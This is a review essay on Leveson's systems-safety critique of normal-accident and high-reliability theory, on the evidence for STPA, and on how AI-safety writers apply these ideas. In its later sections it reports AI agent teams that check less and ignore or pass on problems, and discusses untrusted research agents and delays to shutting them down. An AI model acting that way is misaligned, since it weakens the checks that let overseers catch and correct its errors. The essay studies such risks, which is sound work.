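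Hopkins is convincing on what Reason said, although he was writing for a volume in Reason's honour. Reason's fuller diagram traces workers' errors to their workplace and organisation, and it allows for accidents in which front-line workers made no error. Still, Reason's model differs from STAMP more than Hopkins admits. The diagrams Hopkins reproduces show barriers and the conditions that weaken them, whereas STAMP adds feedback and process models, which explain how the Mars lander could be destroyed even though its parts worked. The hard part was knowing that the lander needed protection against false signals, even if one could call that protection a barrier. This dispute concerns Leveson's treatment of Reason and does not answer her criticism of Perrow or the HRO researchers.

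Another objection is that control from above leaves too little room for judgment at the front line. *The Safety Leadership Paradox* (2016), a conference paper on hazardous industries, cites the 2009 article as an example of "system safety" theory, which it describes as implicitly needing hierarchy and discipline. It accepts that well-designed systems and procedures are the foundation of safety, but argues that organisations also need the improvisation that HRO researchers describe. It attributes accidents partly to leaders' inability to manage the tension between the two.

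Leveson and colleagues had already answered part of this. They write that "control" does not imply a strict military command structure, because policies, shared values and organisational culture also control behaviour. By that definition, a carrier crew's habit of watching one another's work is a form of control, and HRO practices fit within STAMP.

If control is defined broadly enough to include every influence on behaviour, then every accident involves inadequate control by definition, and no accident could count against the model. Critics of Perrow found a similar problem in his theory. Leveson set a more modest standard in 2004, when she wrote that STAMP's underlying hypothesis is that systems theory is "a useful way to analyze accidents". Researchers can test usefulness by checking whether analysts who use STAMP's methods find more real hazards than analysts who use other methods.

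### Evidence from the method's proponents

Leveson and colleagues report two studies they did for NASA. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, they found gaps in a proposed new structure for making safety decisions. They later modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and go on to Mars, from Congress and the White House down to engineering work. In that simulation, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because haste led to more rework, and it made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both schedule and budget. The result surprised managers, who found the analysis compelling, but it is a prediction that depends on how the model links haste to rework, and not an observation of what happened at NASA.

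Leveson and John Thomas make the broadest claim in their 2018 *STPA Handbook*. They write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found every accident cause those methods found and many more, often involving software or interactions without any failure. In some comparisons the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. However, Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates and cite mainly presentations at MIT workshops on it, which makes this evidence less impressive than it would otherwise be.

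The best-known example from industry comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account by Thomas and Google's Tim Falzone. In the pilot study they describe, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a judgment about what might have happened, and Thomas co-wrote the handbook.

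In a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 outage that shows why Google was interested. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its allowance. Because it received figures that understated an important service's usage, it calculated a quota that was far too low. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The designers had paid much more attention to the quota calculation than to the feedback behind it.

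Falzone and Sloss say that Google's engineers have since found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble, and that each analysis took some weeks of work. They don't say how many of these scenarios the company's other methods would have found. Safety and reliability are also less distinct in their example, because Google's engineers use STPA largely to keep services running, so the loss they want to prevent is a failure of reliability. HRO researchers could say much the same about a power grid.

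### Independent tests

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each component could fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, used the methods to find safety requirements for the software in a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used all three methods once, each on a different system.

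| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but it also took longest. Its lead over FMEA in the number of requirements shrinks from about a third to about a tenth when measured per hour of work. The first column measures each method's share of everything the students found with all three, so longer lists score higher and hazards that everyone missed aren't counted. Each group submitted a joint list, so there are only three lists for each method. The researchers were independent of Leveson, although a student in their research group was developing software for STPA.

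More recent studies have scored analysts against benchmarks, marking them down for false alarms as well as missed risks. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured validity, meaning how well the results match the benchmark, and reliability in another sense, meaning whether the same analyst gets the same results a second time. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods scored only weak to moderate on both measures, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

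McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, got a better result for STPA, which had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best overall score of the four methods tested. However, the workplace was hypothetical, and only one analyst used each method, so the STPA analyst may have been better at the job.

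The evidence is no stronger for CAST, the companion method for investigating accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared CAST with two alternatives and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. In a separate study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose*, they call for more work to show that such methods are effective.

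Some of the inconsistency may arise because a good control structure is hard to draw. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that the company's trainers found this very hard to teach in a two-day workshop. Participants particularly struggled to choose the right level of detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its staff learned the concepts, but only after a series of seminars and workshops.

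Even a good analysis leaves managers with a long list of scenarios and no probabilities. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to a form of radiotherapy, notes that the method identifies hazards but does not assess the size of the risks. The analysts therefore had to prioritize, and they chose the scenarios of most interest to the local hospital department, based on its recent experience and the gaps it perceived in its safeguards. They acknowledge that this ranking was subjective and would not carry over to other departments.

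## How is the critique used in arguments about AI companies?

Writers on AI mostly use the critique for one idea, that safety is a property of a whole system, not of the AI model inside it. Several take the idea from Leveson's books or the *STPA Handbook* rather than from the 2009 article. At least two papers cite the article, but for narrower points than its case against Perrow and the HRO researchers. These writers are mainly academics, although one, Andrew Smart, works at Google Research.

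### Two papers that cite the article

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) as a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk that AI permanently curtails humanity's potential. They cite the 2009 article when they argue that researchers shouldn't have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. Such a requirement assumes that accidents come from a simple chain of causes, and it excludes work that helps indirectly, for instance by making safety features cheaper or improving a company's safety culture.

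Counting research that improves safety indirectly is consistent with Leveson's objection to chains of events, but it makes it harder to rule research out, since almost any research might help indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore propose that researchers measure both whether a method improves a safety score and whether it makes the model more capable in general, because a more capable model can be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. More accurate image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs. A researcher who raises both scores together has not shown that the method makes the model safer than general improvements in capability would have. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument.

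The guide also recommends counting "nines of reliability". Something that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely and lets civilisation last ten times longer on average. Although this seems to conflict with the article the guide cites, it does not confuse reliability with safety, because "success" here means that the whole of civilisation avoids catastrophe. A company would confuse the two if it counted nines for a single component. A filter that blocks 99.99% of the harmful requests it was designed to recognise has four nines, but it may not block other kinds.

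Hendrycks and Mazeika also put redundancy first in their list of design principles, but Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective measures. The list includes loose coupling, which Hendrycks and Mazeika credit to Perrow, and an appendix adds practices from high reliability organizations, such as studying near misses.

The second paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), takes the other side in a dispute about what AI safety should focus on. Kroll and colleagues think that worry about hypothetical future AI draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do. They criticize an earlier paper led by Hendrycks, among other works, for treating AI as too novel for traditional ideas of safety. That criticism does not fit the 2022 guide, which borrows one of Leveson's diagrams of a control structure.

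The "AUC" in the title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model distinguishes one kind of case from another. Kroll and colleagues argue that no such score can show that a system is safe. They describe a US model that selected patients for extra care, using each patient's past health costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem.

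The argument against benchmarks relies on other sources, including Leveson's books. Kroll and colleagues cite the 2009 article later, when they discuss whether adding controls makes a complex system safer or only more complex. They side with Leveson, arguing that controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. They consider redesigning the system to remove a hazard better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

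Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest an AUC-type score as one measure of progress in safety research. This use is more modest than the one Kroll and colleagues criticize, because researchers can use a score to compare two methods without certifying that any product is safe. But a company could easily present the same score as evidence of safety.

Kroll and colleagues still draw on the older theories despite the critique. They agree with Perrow that failure is normal in complex systems, and they recommend practices from high reliability organisations, such as investigating small anomalies and sharing responsibility for safety while making clear who decides. They add that managers cannot install a safety culture like a piece of software. Engineers were free to object to the Challenger launch and did so repeatedly, but they had no power to stop it.

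Kroll and colleagues give Google's "error budget" as an example of a practice that does affect decisions. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if the service exceeds it, the team is expected to delay new features. Leaders can override the budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is a tool for reliability, which accepts some failure, and that it works because Google has its own reasons to keep services running. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outside pressure such as regulation is needed.

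### Dobbe's charge against the International AI Safety Report

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's ideas to AI most directly. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he takes seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World*, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of his examples is a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver when the car, on Autopilot, failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck in that position, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. As with the Mars Polar Lander, making the existing parts more reliable would not have addressed the problem. Dobbe would require the manufacturer either to make the vision system able to detect such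 trucks or to restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the same lesson to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The report concludes that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from AI models. Dobbe objects that this treats safety as the reliability of a model. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because forecasters update them with new measurements and pilots know how to respond to a sudden change. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. He would prefer simpler models or no AI in many safety-critical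 settings.

The charge is only partly fair. The report defines the safety of an AI system narrowly, as the avoidance of harmful outputs, but its examples include use for nefarious purposes. As Dobbe acknowledges, it also describes system safety as a way of managing risks across engineering and organisations, though it leaves this out of its executive summary. The sentence he criticises could be about reliability in the engineers' sense, but it can equally mean that nobody has found a way to enforce a safety constraint on the model, which is what an analyst using STAMP would want to know.

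The comparison with weather forecasts is also limited because pilots can see a storm for themselves and fly around it. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code may act before anyone has checked its work, so the surrounding system has fewer chances to correct a mistake. The more a company lets a model do unsupervised, the more the system's safety depends on how the model behaves. Dobbe could reply that this is a reason to give the model less freedom.

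### Applying STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani did most of the analysis, drawing on published work and conversations with developers and users. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

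The four steps of STPA carried over, but the researchers had to adapt them:

- **Losses.** They added harms such as a loss of privacy or creativity to the usual deaths, injuries and damage.
- **System boundaries.** They drew boundaries around the work of building and using a model instead of around the model, because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns.
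- **Controllers.** A sepsis alarm is normally an aid to the doctor. If a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alarm in effect controls the doctor.
- **Loss scenarios.** They added cases in which a company retrains or updates a model, or people find new uses for it, and the old safeguards no longer fit.

Rismani and colleagues also found familiar organisational gaps. For instance, teams often build image generators with datasets that other people assembled, and the two groups have no way to tell each other about problems. The researchers checked the hazards they identified against published research and with experts, but did not test whether another method would have found the same ones.

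Mylius analysed a scenario closer to the concerns of leading AI companies, in which a company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent with secret code. He started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. He used STPA to identify technical, human and organisational factors that the sketch had not made explicit, such as a conflict between research deadlines and security that could delay a shutdown. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these factors, and the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. He analysed only one scenario, on paper, so his work shows that STPA can produce useful questions about AI but not that it is better than the alternatives.

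Mylius reported in September 2025 that leading AI companies had all published safety frameworks, but that none described in detail a structured way of finding hazards. He suggests that a company have one or two people analyse a single threat with STPA, compare their results with what its existing methods found, and record the cost. He expects companies to object that STPA is slow, subjective and unfamiliar to their staff. He answers that they can limit the analysis to the worst losses, and that expert judgment may be the best available guide when data is scarce. He also thinks AI models could do part of the work, because STPA breaks it into small steps that people can check.

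A more basic objection is that AI models lack the specifications that STAMP seems to expect. Kroll and colleagues ask whether the method needs to change for systems that engineers specify "inductively rather than procedurally", so that the system learns from examples instead of following written rules. The Mars lander's engineers could have compared the software's written requirements with the behaviour of the lander's legs, but there is no such document describing what a language model will do in a new situation. In STPA, analysts also look for flaws in a controller's process model, but nobody can simply read such a model out of a neural network.

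The objection does not rule out STPA. Analysts can treat the model as a component that might issue any command, and ask what else would keep the system out of danger. Mylius's scenario does this, since it assumes that the agent's trustworthiness is unknown. But safeguards that must hold whatever the model does are likely to make it less useful. Analysts also cannot list in advance all the losses from a model with countless possible uses, so they have to choose a particular use, as Rismani and colleagues did with storyboards.

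Kroll and colleagues also worry that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is safe. STAMP could then become another benchmark.

### High reliability and organisational drift

Other writers on AI draw directly on the theories that Leveson and colleagues criticised. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses both theories and suggests that someone might one day turn HRO findings into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile them, using work by Shrivastava and colleagues that Perrow dismissed in 2009. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites HRO principles in support of a code of conduct for researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends HRO practices to AI companies but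 says companies will have to go beyond them.

The most demanding version comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), who argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the AI and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation (HRO). He says nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. His example is face recognition at public events in South Wales, where police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms. A well-organised force could check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera couldn't do so while facing someone who may be armed.

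Dietterich's rule against deployment holds up well against the 2009 critique, because it depends on whether a particular organisation can handle a particular task. Two of his other proposals are more doubtful. He wants AI systems to combine several different models so that no single one can introduce a critical error, but if the models learned from similar data, they may all fail together, like the O-rings on Challenger. He also wants AI to watch its human colleagues for signs such as overconfidence and to halt operations when it finds them. This resembles a sailor's power to abort a carrier landing, but it is safe only where stopping is safe, and halting a surgical robot during an operation may not be safe.

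Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are much less optimistic about organisations. They take their central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings because flight after flight returned safely. Barkett and colleagues look for four causes of such drift in AI companies:

1. Competition makes safety work look like a delay.
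2. Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer.
3. Safety staff's concerns do not reach the people who decide.
4. Companies write and enforce the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure. Leveson reached a similar view of drift through Rasmussen's work, but Barkett and colleagues rely on Vaughan, Perrow and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

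Their evidence has the opposite bias from that of the HRO studies, because they chose three well-documented disasters: Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They therefore cannot say how many organisations had the same problems without a disaster. They acknowledge this, and also that what they see in AI companies could be a sign of learning instead of drift. To tell the two apart, they propose studying how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is drifting. This is a better test than either side of the older debate offered, because researchers can carry it out before an accident.

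### Do AI companies resemble the HROs?

Leveson and colleagues argued that HRO practices succeeded under unusual conditions. AI companies seem to lack most of those conditions, which suggests that the practices may not transfer easily. This is an inference from the works above, not a finding of any of them.

The first condition was stable technology. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas none of the leading AI companies is much more than ten years old. AI models are also retrained and updated, which Rismani and colleagues had to allow for in STPA, so experience with one version may not hold for the next.

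People in high reliability organisations also had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations. AI companies can see every number inside their models and test the models as often as they like, but this does not tell them why a model acts as it does. The people Rismani and colleagues consulted said they had little insight into what their models had learned. According to Dobbe's summary, the *International AI Safety Report* lists developers' poor understanding of how their models work among the obstacles to managing risk.

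Safety rarely got in the way of the HROs' other goals, whereas AI companies compete to release products first. Even the US Navy has sacrificed safety for speed. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

Feedback matters more in STAMP than in HRO theory, and the feedback on AI companies also has gaps. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to judge leading models builds up inside the companies that make them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. They recommend independent evaluators whose access does not depend on a company's cooperation, and anonymous, no-fault incident reporting like that in aviation. These measures would give outsiders more information, but they would make a company safer only if someone with the authority to change a decision acted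 on the findings.

AI systems increasingly work in teams, which creates the kind of interaction Leveson and colleagues warned about. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference arose because agents in a team checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. A company that copied the carriers' buddy system by adding more AI reviewers might gain little unless it also made one of them responsible for safety.
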